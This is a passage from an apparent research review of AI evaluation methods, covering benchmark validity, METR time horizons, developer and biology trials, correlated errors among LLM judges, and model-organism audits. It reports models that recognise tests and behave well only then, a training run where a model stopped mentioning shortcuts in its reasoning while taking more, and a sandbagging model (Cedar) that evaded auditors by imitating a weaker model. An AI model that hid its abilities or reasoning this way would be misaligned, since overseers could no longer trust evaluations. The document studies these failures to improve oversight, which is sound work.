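Ren, Basart and colleagues had reported a broader version of this problem in *Safetywashing* (2024), finding that many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with general capability. Desai and colleagues agree that some benchmarks labelled bias, ethics, privacy or unsafe behaviour may really measure capability. On average, though, these benchmarks' correlations with capability were only 0.04 greater in magnitude than their correlations with other safety concepts. The overlap is a good reason to check each benchmark, but it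 does not show that safety benchmarks in general measure capability instead of safety.

On privacy and unsafe behaviour, more capable models tended to do worse. This is unsurprising for at least one of the benchmarks, WMDP, which consists of questions about hazardous knowledge, so a model that knows more will look more dangerous. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of the 1,000 WMDP questions, and Desai and colleagues counted refusals as wrong answers. A low score could therefore mean either that a model lacks the knowledge (capability) or that it will not share it (propensity). Removing the model's safeguards would change only its propensity.

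### The same questions under different conditions

Even a single benchmark can measure different things, depending on how evaluators run it. Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, took 401 questions from BBQ and SafetyBench, a benchmark with seven categories of safety problem. They put each question to GPT-5.3 Instant through ChatGPT's website and through the API, the connection that software developers and most evaluators use. They asked each question three times per condition, with web search on and off, and collected 4,812 responses within a week.

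With search off, the website was slightly less accurate than the API on both benchmarks. Turning search on lowered accuracy by up to 8 percentage points and reversed their ranking on one benchmark. In some conditions, repeated runs gave inconsistent answers to as many as 21% of the questions. The model also answered some questions in one setting that it refused in another. The API gives access to something close to the bare model, whereas the website adds OpenAI's instructions, moderation and search. Encarnación and colleagues therefore do not need to assume that either route was faulty, and the models cannot have changed much in a week. A developer might need the API result to understand the model and the website result to see what hundreds of millions of users will get.

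Changing the questions can matter too. Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, propose judging a ranking by its predictive validity, meaning how well it forecasts the ranking on new cases. They cite a contest in which AI agents from 149 teams handled industrial maintenance tasks. The organisers published one set of scores and kept a second test hidden. For planning, the two rankings correlated at 0.69 across 20 entries, although hidden scores averaged 11.3 points lower. For carrying out tasks, the correlation was −0.13 across 13 entries, with a confidence interval from −0.64 to 0.45, so the result is compatible with a strong reversal or with moderate agreement. Patel and colleagues rightly treat it as only suggestive.

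### Time horizons

Benchmarks resemble each other, but larger disagreements arise between benchmarks and trials in which people do real work. A well-known example comes from software, where the American nonprofit METR has used both.

METR's time horizon expresses a model's ability in human working time. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR first estimates how long an expert would take on each task, then fits a logistic curve to each model's successes and failures. One way to write it is

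P = σ(β(log h − log t)),

where t is the human time, h is the horizon and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. This is the exam formula again, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty. If t equals h, the chance of success is one half. A stricter standard gives a much shorter horizon. With β = 0.8 and natural logarithms, for instance, a model with a horizon of 40 hours would succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of up to about 7 hours.

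In March 2025, the leading model's time horizon was about an hour, and horizons had been doubling roughly every seven months since 2019. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated these figures in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, after METR added much longer tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the doubling time had fallen to about 3.6 months and that recent models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

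The trend is more reliable than the exact time horizons. METR (2026) measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the rest. Faisal notes that most human times in the November tasks are also estimates. Uncertainty also grows when a model can do nearly every task in the test. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the pseudonymous forum writer ErnestScribbler (2026), found that a consistent error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between people, would multiply or divide horizons by 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, though it could be further off if METR had recruited stronger people for the harder tasks.

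The time a task takes humans is also an imperfect measure of its difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used data on 228 tasks and 26 models, without assuming a particular relationship between difficulty and human time. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI, but beyond 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily. Progress from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

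Time horizons also don't cover every skill that research needs. METR staff graded new AI evaluations that models had designed and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal still reports progress, with Claude Opus 5.5 reaching "borderline above the bar", whereas every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. The same models could do long programming tasks and still fall short here. This disagreement comes from a difference in concepts, because automatically checkable programming and the judgement to design a good experiment are different abilities, even if both belong to "AI research".

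Companies' internal data show an even larger gap. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons at an 80% success rate on real work inside OpenAI and Google with estimates based on METR's chart. The internal horizons were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, while the estimates were 33 and 41 times as long, or roughly 9 and 6 hours. Naam matched the models, so newer models cannot explain the gap. Some of it may be conversion error, because the long horizons were converted from a composite index of benchmark scores rather than measured by METR. The rest probably reflects the tasks, because employees give AI messy work that depends on knowledge of the company, while benchmark designers write self-contained tasks. The longer horizon is better for tracking progress and the shorter for predicting how much unsupervised work an employee can hand over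 today, so neither should be called the true one.

### Trials with software developers

METR had found a similar gap in a randomized trial. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked for years on large, established software projects. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and the researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI for each one. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, leading models at the time.

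The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed that it had cut it by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer with AI. METR started a follow-up in August 2025 with some of the same developers and many new ones, and published the results in February 2026:

| Developers | AI tools from | Change in working time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 in the original trial | Early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
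| 10 who returned | Late 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new recruits | Late 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Asking people whether AI makes them faster is cheap and the answers are easy to interpret, but the developers in the original trial clearly misjudged the direction of the effect. This is a warning for evaluators who survey staff about how much AI speeds up their work.

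The trial and the time horizons can both be correct despite their conflict, because the time horizons measure what a model can do alone and the trial measured how much time it saves an expert. A horizon of about an hour meant that early 2025 models could complete on their own half of the self-contained tasks that take a skilled person that long. The developers in the trial already knew their projects thoroughly, and their code had to satisfy other maintainers as well as pass automatic tests. They could lose more time writing prompts and correcting the results than the model saved them, even while models were rapidly improving at working alone.

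Newer models probably account for part of the change between the trial and the follow-up, but it is unclear how much, because the intervals for the original and returning developers overlap and the returning developers had also gained experience with AI tools. Between 30% and 50% of the developers in the follow-up also said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. If AI helped most with those tasks, the follow-up understated the benefit. As AI tools become more useful, it gets harder to find people willing to work without them, so this kind of trial becomes less reliable.

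By October 2026 the evidence suggested a much larger effect, though on a different quantity. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times, and AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. A company's progress also depends on computing power, ideas and staff numbers, and AI agents can run experiments that no employee would have had time for, so the estimate doesn't mean that each developer worked twice as fast. Outsiders can't easily check it, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.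 METR also said that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The original trial is therefore poor evidence about today's models, whose horizons are many times as long. Its design is still valuable, because it measured the time people actually took and exposed their mistaken belief.

### Biology exams and laboratory work

The contrast between an exam and a field trial is sharpest in biology. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025) contains 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories, many with images. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to match their specialties. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scored 43.8% and outperformed 94% of the experts. One might expect a model that can troubleshoot experiments better than specialists to be able to guide a beginner through one.

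*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomized trial of that idea. Between June and August 2025, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together resembled producing a virus from genetic material. One group could use language models and the internet, and the other only the internet. The researchers who assessed the results did not know which group each novice was in.

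| | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the whole workflow | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Succeeded at cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. The percentages for the whole workflow amount to about four people in one group and five in the other, so the trial could have detected only a very large effect. It would have had an 80% chance of finding a significant difference only if the true completion rate with language models had been about 22%, more than three times the rate without them. The assisted group did better on four of the five tasks. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that language models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a modest hindrance) to 2.62 (more than a doubling).

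The trial therefore does not show that language models gave novices no help, nor does it show that the virology exam was inaccurate. The exam measured whether a model could answer a well-formed question. A novice in a laboratory has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it, recognise good advice and carry it out skilfully. A model can be excellent at answering questions without removing these other obstacles. The trial is more relevant to concerns about amateurs making weapons, while the exam may better indicate how much a model would help a trained biologist who already has the practical skills.

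The age of the models matters even more here than in software. Anthropic's more worrying judgement about Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 does not contradict the mid-2025 trial, because it concerns much newer models and people with some technical training. The trial's estimate of ability, like any other, is best treated as a lower bound, since novices with more practice at using the models might have got more out of them. To find out how much of the gap between exam and laboratory results comes from using different models and how much from measuring different things, researchers would need to set current models the exam and give the same models to a new group of novices in the same month.

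## Errors that different evaluation methods share

Two evaluation methods that measure the same thing can make the same mistake. Suppose a benchmark and a red-team exercise both test whether a model will help with a cyberattack. If the model recognises both as tests, it can refuse in both and still help a real attacker, so the second refusal adds almost no evidence that the model is safe. An evaluator therefore needs to know what could make both methods wrong before combining their results by multiplying odds.

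### What independence means

Two methods are independent in the sense that matters here if, given the truth about the model, a mistake by one does not make a mistake by the other more likely. For methods A and B and a dangerous model, this means

P(both miss it) = P(A misses it) × P(B misses it),

and the same must hold for false alarms about a safe model. If each method misses 20% of dangerous models, two independent methods will both miss 4% of them. Two methods that always make the same mistakes will both miss 20%. Independent methods still tend to agree, because both respond to whether the model is dangerous, so agreement alone does not reveal whether they share errors.

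*Evidential Diversity and the Triangulation of Phenomena* (Kuorikoski and Marchionni, 2016) argues that whether two methods are independent depends on what causes their errors. Functional MRI tracks oxygen in the blood, while magnetoencephalography tracks tiny currents in the neurons. A fault in one should not affect the other, so if both show activity in the same region of the brain, that region is probably active. But to infer what the person is thinking, researchers using either method rely on the same hypotheses about what each region does. A mistake in those hypotheses would mislead both methods, so they are not independent for that claim. Similarly, a benchmark and a red-team exercise may be fairly independent evidence of how a model behaves in tests, but much less independent as evidence of how it will behave in ordinary use.

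Two methods that measure different kinds of signal can also share an error. Economists use simple games to test whether people care about fairness, such as by seeing whether a player will give up money to punish an unfair offer. Neuroscientists have scanned players' brains during the same games. If the players are reacting to some other feature of the experiment, the scans will record that reaction too and seem to confirm a concern for fairness. To address this, Kuorikoski and Marchionni suggest changing the game or using a drug to alter the players' emotional response directly. A probe that reads a model's activations during a benchmark has the same weakness, because the model is still in an artificial situation.

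Some methods are nearly the same despite their different names. In interpretability research, activation patching replaces some of a model's activations to find which ones affect its output. The replacements can be average values or values from another input. *Verdict Tier 4*, part of a framework for grading such research, treats agreement between these variants as closer to replication than to triangulation, because both make the same assumptions about what the replacement does. AdvBench and HarmBench, two widely used sets of harmful requests, have a related problem. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, found that their prompts resembled each other about three times as closely as they resembled real users' queries. Real attackers' requests may be closer to the benchmarks, but two sets from the same narrow range are not independent samples of what attackers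 might ask.

The philosopher Jonah Schupbach doubts that scientists need independence. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains from a wildflower jiggling in water, then saw the same motion in other pollens. Schupbach points out in *Robustness, Diversity of Evidence, and Probabilistic Independence* that these experiments had nearly everything in common, including the water and the surroundings, so if one was misleading, the others probably were too. The later experiments were still useful because they ruled out the idea that the first flower's unusual pollen caused the motion. Brown then tested powdered minerals, which ruled out a vital force in living matter as the cause. Kuorikoski and Marchionni reply that methods need to be independent only with respect to plausible causes of error, and that changing the pollen is a narrower strategy than triangulation.

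In *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, Schupbach generalises the example into a rule that a new method is useful if it can rule out a rival explanation that the earlier methods did not. Evaluators will probably find this rule easier to apply than a formal test of independence. A model may have passed a benchmark because it is safe, the judge overlooked a harmful answer, the model recognised the test, or training taught it to hide what the benchmark tests for. A second benchmark with the same judge does not rule out any of the last three explanations.

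### Shared judges

Auditing agents and many benchmarks rely on a language model as a judge, so if both use the same model, its mistakes can cause errors in both. Using a different judge for each method helps only if the models make different mistakes.

Language models often make the same mistakes, so a model used to grade others can miss errors it shares with them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 models on one multiple-choice leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second, compared with 33% and 13% if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company agreed more often when wrong, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. Kim and colleagues then used one model's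 answers to grade the others. It gave too much credit to models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake.

When models agree on an answer marked wrong, the answer key may also be at fault. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that 37 models all failed. On seven of them, at least 36 models chose the same answer, and the paper attributes such agreement to flaws in the test. Some of the measured correlation between models' errors may therefore come from correct answers that were marked wrong.

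Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of similarity that allows for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

For example, two independent models that each get 90% of four-option questions right would agree on about 81%. If they agree on 90%, κ is about 0.46. Goel and colleagues compared each of 130 models only with models of similar accuracy from other developers, and similarity still rose with ability. They also had nine models judge the written answers of 39 others without an answer key. Every judge tended to give higher scores to models similar to itself, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. One Qwen judge rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67% correct, although the Qwen model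 had scored 41% and the Llama model 51% on multiple-choice versions of the questions. Choosing a judge from another company therefore does not remove this bias if the judge makes similar mistakes.

A panel of judges contains less evidence than its size suggests. With k judges whose errors have an average correlation of r, the effective number of independent judges is

k / (1 + (k − 1)r).

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more similar judges could not raise that number above about 2.6. The majority was right 72% of the time, whereas independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been right about 94% of the time. Even unanimous verdicts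 were right only 91% of the time. Kohli counted the majority opinion of 100 people as the correct answer, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences.

Kohli's results partly support relying on one method. On a second set of sentences, the best judge scored 84.2% and the panel scored 77.7%, and weighting the panel's votes by accuracy helped little. But the best judge was Qwen3-32B on the first set and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the second, so a user without reliable answers to similar questions would not have known which to choose.

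Newer judges are more accurate but share more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on RewardBench, a collection of paired answers in which one is better. The three were right 92% of the time on average, and their errors had a correlation of 0.56. If each judge is wrong 8% of the time and their errors are independent, a second judge has an 8% chance of being wrong where the first is wrong. With a correlation of 0.56, that chance is about 60%. Errors were about as correlated among judges from different companies as among three Gemini models, so a shared developer does not explain the overlap. Adjusting for the difficulty of the questions also made little difference.

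On a dataset about safety, the same three judges did much worse:

| Judges | Average accuracy on the safety data | Accuracy of the majority | Effective number of judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 65% | 69.0% | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 71% | 68.0% | 1.4 |
| The same three and three Gemini models | 68% | 67.3% | 2.0 |
| All eleven | 67% | 71.3% | 3.1 |

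Three independent judges that are each 71% accurate would reach a correct majority about 80% of the time. These three did so 68% of the time, which is below their average individual accuracy. Adding five weaker models to the six strong ones raised the majority's accuracy, because the two groups made different mistakes. The comparison used only 300 pairs of answers, so a difference of a few points could be due to chance. Some of the gain may also come from ties, since six judges can tie and Hossain and colleagues counted ties as wrong. On RewardBench, where the strong judges were far more accurate than the weak ones, the three from different companies were more accurate together (93.3%) than all eleven (91.5%).

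This problem is easier to measure than most shared errors, because people can check a sample of the judges' verdicts. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted answers to estimate how accurate the judges are and which mistakes they share. *JuryProbe* (2026) focuses on false claims that a whole panel accepts, and sends the risky acceptances to be checked against evidence. In a safety evaluation, people would examine some of the answers that every judge called harmless, as well as those on which the judges disagreed.

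### Models that recognise tests

Even a perfect judge would not help if the model behaved well only because it recognised the test. Such evaluation awareness can affect a benchmark, a red-team exercise and an automated audit at once, even if different organisations run them. It can also affect capability evaluations, because a model that recognises a test may hide what it can do. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) addresses evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance together in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

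A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour, and a model that does change its behaviour may not look safer. Hsu and Arnesen's models did worse in tests than in real use. The rate at which a model writes that it is probably being tested is only a rough guide to the problem, because it leaves out cases where the model recognises the test without saying so and includes cases where recognition made no difference.

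An evaluator with white-box access can try to suppress the model's recognition that it is being tested. The evaluator first looks for a pattern in the activations that distinguishes situations the model takes for tests from those it takes for real use. Subtracting that pattern during the evaluation should make the model treat the test more like real use. If harmful behaviour then becomes more common, the earlier clean results were probably due in part to recognition. But changing activations can have side effects, such as the false confessions in AuditBench, so the evaluator should also subtract unrelated patterns of the same size to check whether disturbing the model is enough to cause the harmful behaviour.

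Models' ability to recognize tests also makes it hard to measure how well an evaluation works. Evaluators can estimate how often a method catches dangerous models by trying it on a model they already know is dangerous. Kaur warns that if the model they want to judge behaves differently when it suspects a test, this estimate will be too high and a clean result will be weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

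### Three clean results that are worth less than two

Suppose that an evaluator has three instruments. Each has an 80% chance of catching a dangerous model that does not recognise the test, and raises a false alarm on 10% of safe models. Half of all dangerous models recognise the tests and pass every one. The other half pass each test with probability 0.2, so the likelihood ratio of k clean results is

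(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2ᵏ) / 0.9ᵏ.

The table compares this with three instruments that have the same individual error rates but err independently. Each instrument misses 60% of dangerous models overall, so its ratio is 0.6/0.9, and the three ratios can be multiplied because the errors are independent. The percentages assume that 10% of models are dangerous to begin with.

| Clean results | Ratio with shared recognition | Chance that the model is dangerous | Ratio with independent errors | Chance that the model is dangerous |
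|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 6.9% | 0.667 | 6.9% |
| 2 | 0.642 | 6.7% | 0.444 | 4.7% |
| 3 | 0.691 | 7.1% | 0.296 | 3.2% |
| 7 | 1.045 | 10.4% | 0.059 | 0.6% |

If dangerous models that recognise one test recognise them all, a second clean result is very weak evidence of safety, and a third is slight evidence of danger. Of every 100 dangerous models, 52 pass the first two tests, and 50 of those recognise the tests. These 52 therefore pass the third test 97% of the time, while safe models pass it only 90% of the time because of false alarms. By the seventh test, a dangerous model is more likely than a safe one to have passed every test.

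The rise depends on the assumption that models that recognise the tests never set off a false alarm. If they set off as many as safe models do, the ratios for one, two and three clean results are 0.611, 0.525 and 0.505, and further tests bring the ratio closer to 0.5 but never below it. Evaluators should therefore not treat a perfect record as a warning sign unless they have good reason to think safe models would sometimes fail. But under either assumption, no number of these tests can reduce the odds that the model is dangerous by more than half.

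Making the tests harder to recognise would help much more than adding similar ones. If only a tenth of dangerous models recognised them, a single clean result would have a ratio of 0.31, lower than any number of clean results could give in the original example. Adding even a fairly weak instrument would also help if it worked equally well on models that recognise tests. After three clean results, a fourth from the same kind of test would raise the ratio from 0.69 to 0.76. A clean result from an instrument that caught only 40% of dangerous models, whether or not they recognise tests, would lower it to 0.46. Monitoring a limited release might be such an instrument, since the model would be in real use, but it could already do some harm by then.

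### Why more tests cannot reveal more than the policy behind them

Kaur, who also calculates how large a benchmark must be to detect rare harms, gives a more general reason for the limit. Suppose that a model which suspects a test adopts one policy for all tests, such as behaving as a safe model would. Whether the model is dangerous then affects the results only through the policy:

safe or dangerous → policy → results of all the tests.

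By a theorem called the data processing inequality, the last stage of such a chain cannot contain more information about the first stage than the middle stage does. Extra tests can help an evaluator identify the policy more accurately, but they cannot provide information about the first stage that the policy doesn't contain. The evidence from all the tests together therefore has a single upper limit, which can be much lower than the sum of what each test could provide alone.

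The limit is easy to calculate for the version of the example in which models that recognise the tests behave exactly like safe ones. An evaluator who gives a model a 10% chance of being dangerous has 0.47 bits of uncertainty, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Observing the policy directly would remove 0.19 bits on average, or about 40% of the uncertainty, and no number of tests could remove more, because half of the dangerous models follow the same policy as the safe ones.

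This argument applies only to evidence that passes through the policy. Activations might show that the model has recognised a test even when its answers do not, and the model might behave differently in situations it does not suspect are tests. It might also apply its policy inconsistently, for instance by refusing in short conversations but not in the middle of a long programming task. Kaur acknowledges that the argument does not prove how tight the limit is. An evaluator who suspects a shared policy should run fewer tests of the kind the model has already passed and put more effort into catching the model where the policy might not operate.

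### Training against a monitor

Developers can create shared errors by training a model to satisfy an evaluation method. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google did this by accident. A penalty meant to discourage shortcuts, which earn a high score without doing the task as intended, also applied to the model's written reasoning. The model then discussed shortcuts much less, but it did not take fewer of them.

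*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures from Google's safety report. Words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that tend to accompany shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end. Anyone who relied on reading the reasoning would have seen a large improvement while the behaviour was probably getting worse. They would have caught about 89% of shortcuts at the start but only about 64% by the end. If they also wrongly flagged 10% of honest solutions, the likelihood ratio of a clean reading, for a shortcut versus an honest solution, would have risen from 0.12 to 0.40.

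In a comparison run where the penalty did not take the reasoning into account, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant throughout training, which supports the view that the penalty was responsible. Both runs were small and did not contribute to any released model, so the effect could be larger or smaller elsewhere. The figures also do not show that the model was deliberately hiding anything. Training may have made the penalised words less likely, which would mislead a monitor just as badly.

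The damage would extend to every method that uses the model's reasoning. An automated monitor, a human reviewer and an auditing agent with access to the reasoning would all be more likely to miss a shortcut that the model did not mention there. Evaluators also read the reasoning for signs that a model has recognised a test, so a penalty that discouraged the model from mentioning tests could also hide evaluation awareness. Google could detect the problem because it also had the solutions themselves as evidence. Dragan and Popa give the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Under this policy, developers must leave some objectionable reasoning uncorrected, but the reasoning remains useful as evidence.

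Avoiding such penalties may not be enough if a model can control what it writes in its reasoning. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more of this ability than any current model, and that nobody knew this at its release because CoTControl, the benchmark that measures the ability, did not yet exist. Evaluators who relied on the model's reasoning then could not have known how much control it had over their evidence.

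A developer can also weaken a test without using it in training, by repeatedly changing the model until it passes. Suppose a dangerous model has a 20% chance of passing and a safe one has a 90% chance, so the ratio of the two chances is 0.22. The developer makes small changes and releases the first of up to five versions to pass. If the changes do not make the model safer and the result varies at random between versions, a dangerous model has a 67% chance of passing at least once and a safe one is almost certain to, which raises the ratio to 0.67. Reporting every attempt would let outsiders allow for this. The developer could also reserve a different test for the chosen version and run it only once.

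## Black-box, white-box and training-based methods tested on models with planted behaviours

Researchers can measure how often a method catches dangerous models only if they already know which models are dangerous. So they train an unwanted behaviour into a model and ask investigators who know nothing about the behaviour to find it. If they mix in harmless models, they can count false alarms too.

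Researchers call a model made for this purpose a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of people.

### Planting a behaviour and hiding it

Researchers can plant a behaviour in a model by training it on example conversations in which an assistant behaves that way, or on invented documents, such as research reports, that describe a model with the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues used each method for half of the AuditBench models. They report that the models trained on documents at first admitted their behaviour in response to about 51% of test prompts, and those trained on conversations in response to about 9%. They therefore trained all the models not to confess, using a milder method for half and a stronger one for the rest. The stronger method also showed the models their own confessions as examples of what not to say.

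Sandbagging, in which a model conceals its true abilities during a test, needs a different experimental design because a model that hides an ability looks just like one that never had it. Researchers therefore train models to perform well only when given a password, as in the elicitation experiments described earlier. The password lets them prove that the ability is still there.

### A hidden objective and the documents that explained it

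In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave four teams a model with a hidden objective. Developers often train a language model with a reward model, a second model that scores answers in place of human raters. The researchers first trained their model on documents about an invented Oxford study, which had supposedly found that all reward models share 52 odd preferences, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to satisfy 47 of these preferences and to conceal why. The teams had to work out that its strange habits were all attempts to get high scores from reward models.

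Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four teams succeeded. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send the model messages. Deeper access seems to have helped, though the training data may have mattered more than the weights.

Later experiments support that reading. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI agents investigating the same model succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the model's training data, but failed with one whose training data left out the invented documents. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that the successful autoencoder may have worked mainly as a complicated way of searching those documents.

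Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then repeated the audit with a newer white-box tool, a natural language autoencoder, which consists of two language models. One turns activations into a few paragraphs of English, and the other tries to reconstruct the activations from the English alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction. The team trained the tool only on general text, but it began as a copy of the model under investigation, so it may have inherited some knowledge of the invented study.

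*What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* (Dubach, 2026) reports that agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 with this tool identified the objective without any training data 12% to 15% of the time, four or five times as often as agents without the tool. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. When agents could search the documents from the first stage of training, a plain text search worked well, and the new tool added nothing.

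More data could also make the agents perform worse. Agents that could search only the first-stage documents did better than those that could search the data from every stage. When given later-stage data, the agents tended to assume that the problem had started there and spent most of their time looking in the wrong place.

The new tool helped agents explain the model's habits but not find more of them. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports almost the opposite result on a replica of the model. An introspection adapter is a small set of extra weights. Researchers train it on many models with known planted behaviours until each model describes its own behaviour when asked, then attach it to an unfamiliar model. The replica reported 2 of the 52 preferences without the adapter and 16 with it, but never mentioned the objective behind them. An auditor might therefore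 benefit from both tools, although the two experiments used different underlying models and neither combined the tools.

One model is too few to show which tool is better. *AI Safety at the Frontier* points out that success on a few hand-built models may be due to how the researchers built them.

### Five models, two of them sandbagging

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, made the task harder by including harmless models that looked suspicious. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to say which were sandbagging and on which tasks. The blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, then another 80 in which it could also train the models. It could compare each model with a small model it knew was harmless. The table gives the blue team's estimates of the probability that each model was sandbagging.

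| Model | What it really was | Before training was allowed | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on one set of hacking tasks | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless, with a habit of using double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless, but sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless: a copy of the small comparison model, padded to look bigger | 95% | 95% |

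The blue team classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. If it had called all five harmless, it would have been right about three. The team's confidence percentages are probably exaggerated, because to win it had to be at least 90% confident that each sandbagger was sandbagging. But the team also wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was the model hiding the most.

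Cedar went undetected because the red team had trained it to imitate a real, weaker model, including the probabilities that model gave each possible next word, so its wrong answers looked like genuine mistakes. Changing the prompt did not expose it either. The blue team expected prompt changes to improve a sandbagging model more than a harmless one, but harmless models sometimes improved just as much, even with prompts unrelated to the task, and Cedar improved less than Yew.

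Reviewers also suspected harmless models after reading their transcripts. An AI agent that reviewed Baobab's transcripts thought its accuracy of 49.9% was suspiciously close to half. The most striking mistake involved Yew, the trusted comparison model with extra layers that did nothing. The blue team expected better performance from a model of its apparent size and mistook its ordinary errors for deliberate ones, even though the team could read the transcripts.

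These methods had worked better in a practice round with simpler models, where the team caught one of two sandbaggers and accused none of the three harmless models. How well the methods work therefore depends heavily on how hard someone has tried to defeat them.

### A correct probe that the team did not trust

The blue team had better evidence about Cedar but hardly used it. The team's linear probes gave Cedar clearly higher deception scores than the comparison model on many tasks, and no other model had such consistently high scores. Later analysis confirmed that Cedar's scores fell when the researchers supplied the password. The difference remained when Taylor and colleagues controlled for whether Cedar had answered correctly, so the probes were not simply detecting wrong answers.

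The team had two reasons for its doubts. It had built the probes from true and false statements that each model processed after being told to play an honest or a dishonest character, so the probes might have learned to detect something about those instructions other than deception. The probes also responded strongly to Baobab's double negatives, which the red team had planted partly to trigger them. The team could see that the double negatives were causing this response, but it had no clean way to subtract their effect.

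A probe's score also means little without a baseline. Maple looked suspicious when the blue team compared scores on the tests with scores on a small set of ordinary conversations, but the difference disappeared with a larger and more varied set. For unexplained reasons, Cedar's probe scores tended to be higher when it played noughts and crosses correctly than when it blundered on purpose.

Checking the probes on known cases did help. Oak's deception score did not rise when the team told it to underperform, so the team rightly discarded that probe. Taylor and colleagues think that a closer look at which words set off Cedar's probe could have increased confidence in it too, though without making its evidence indisputable. The game also required evidence for each accusation that a referee scored at least 4 out of 7 for how easy it was to follow, which puts a probe at a disadvantage even when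 it is right.

According to Taylor and colleagues, the blue team would have made somewhat better predictions if it had relied more on the probes, but it could not have known this during the game. The transcripts made Cedar look innocent while the probes made it look guilty, and the team did not know how accurate either method was on models like these, which it would have needed to know to use the weighted vote described earlier.

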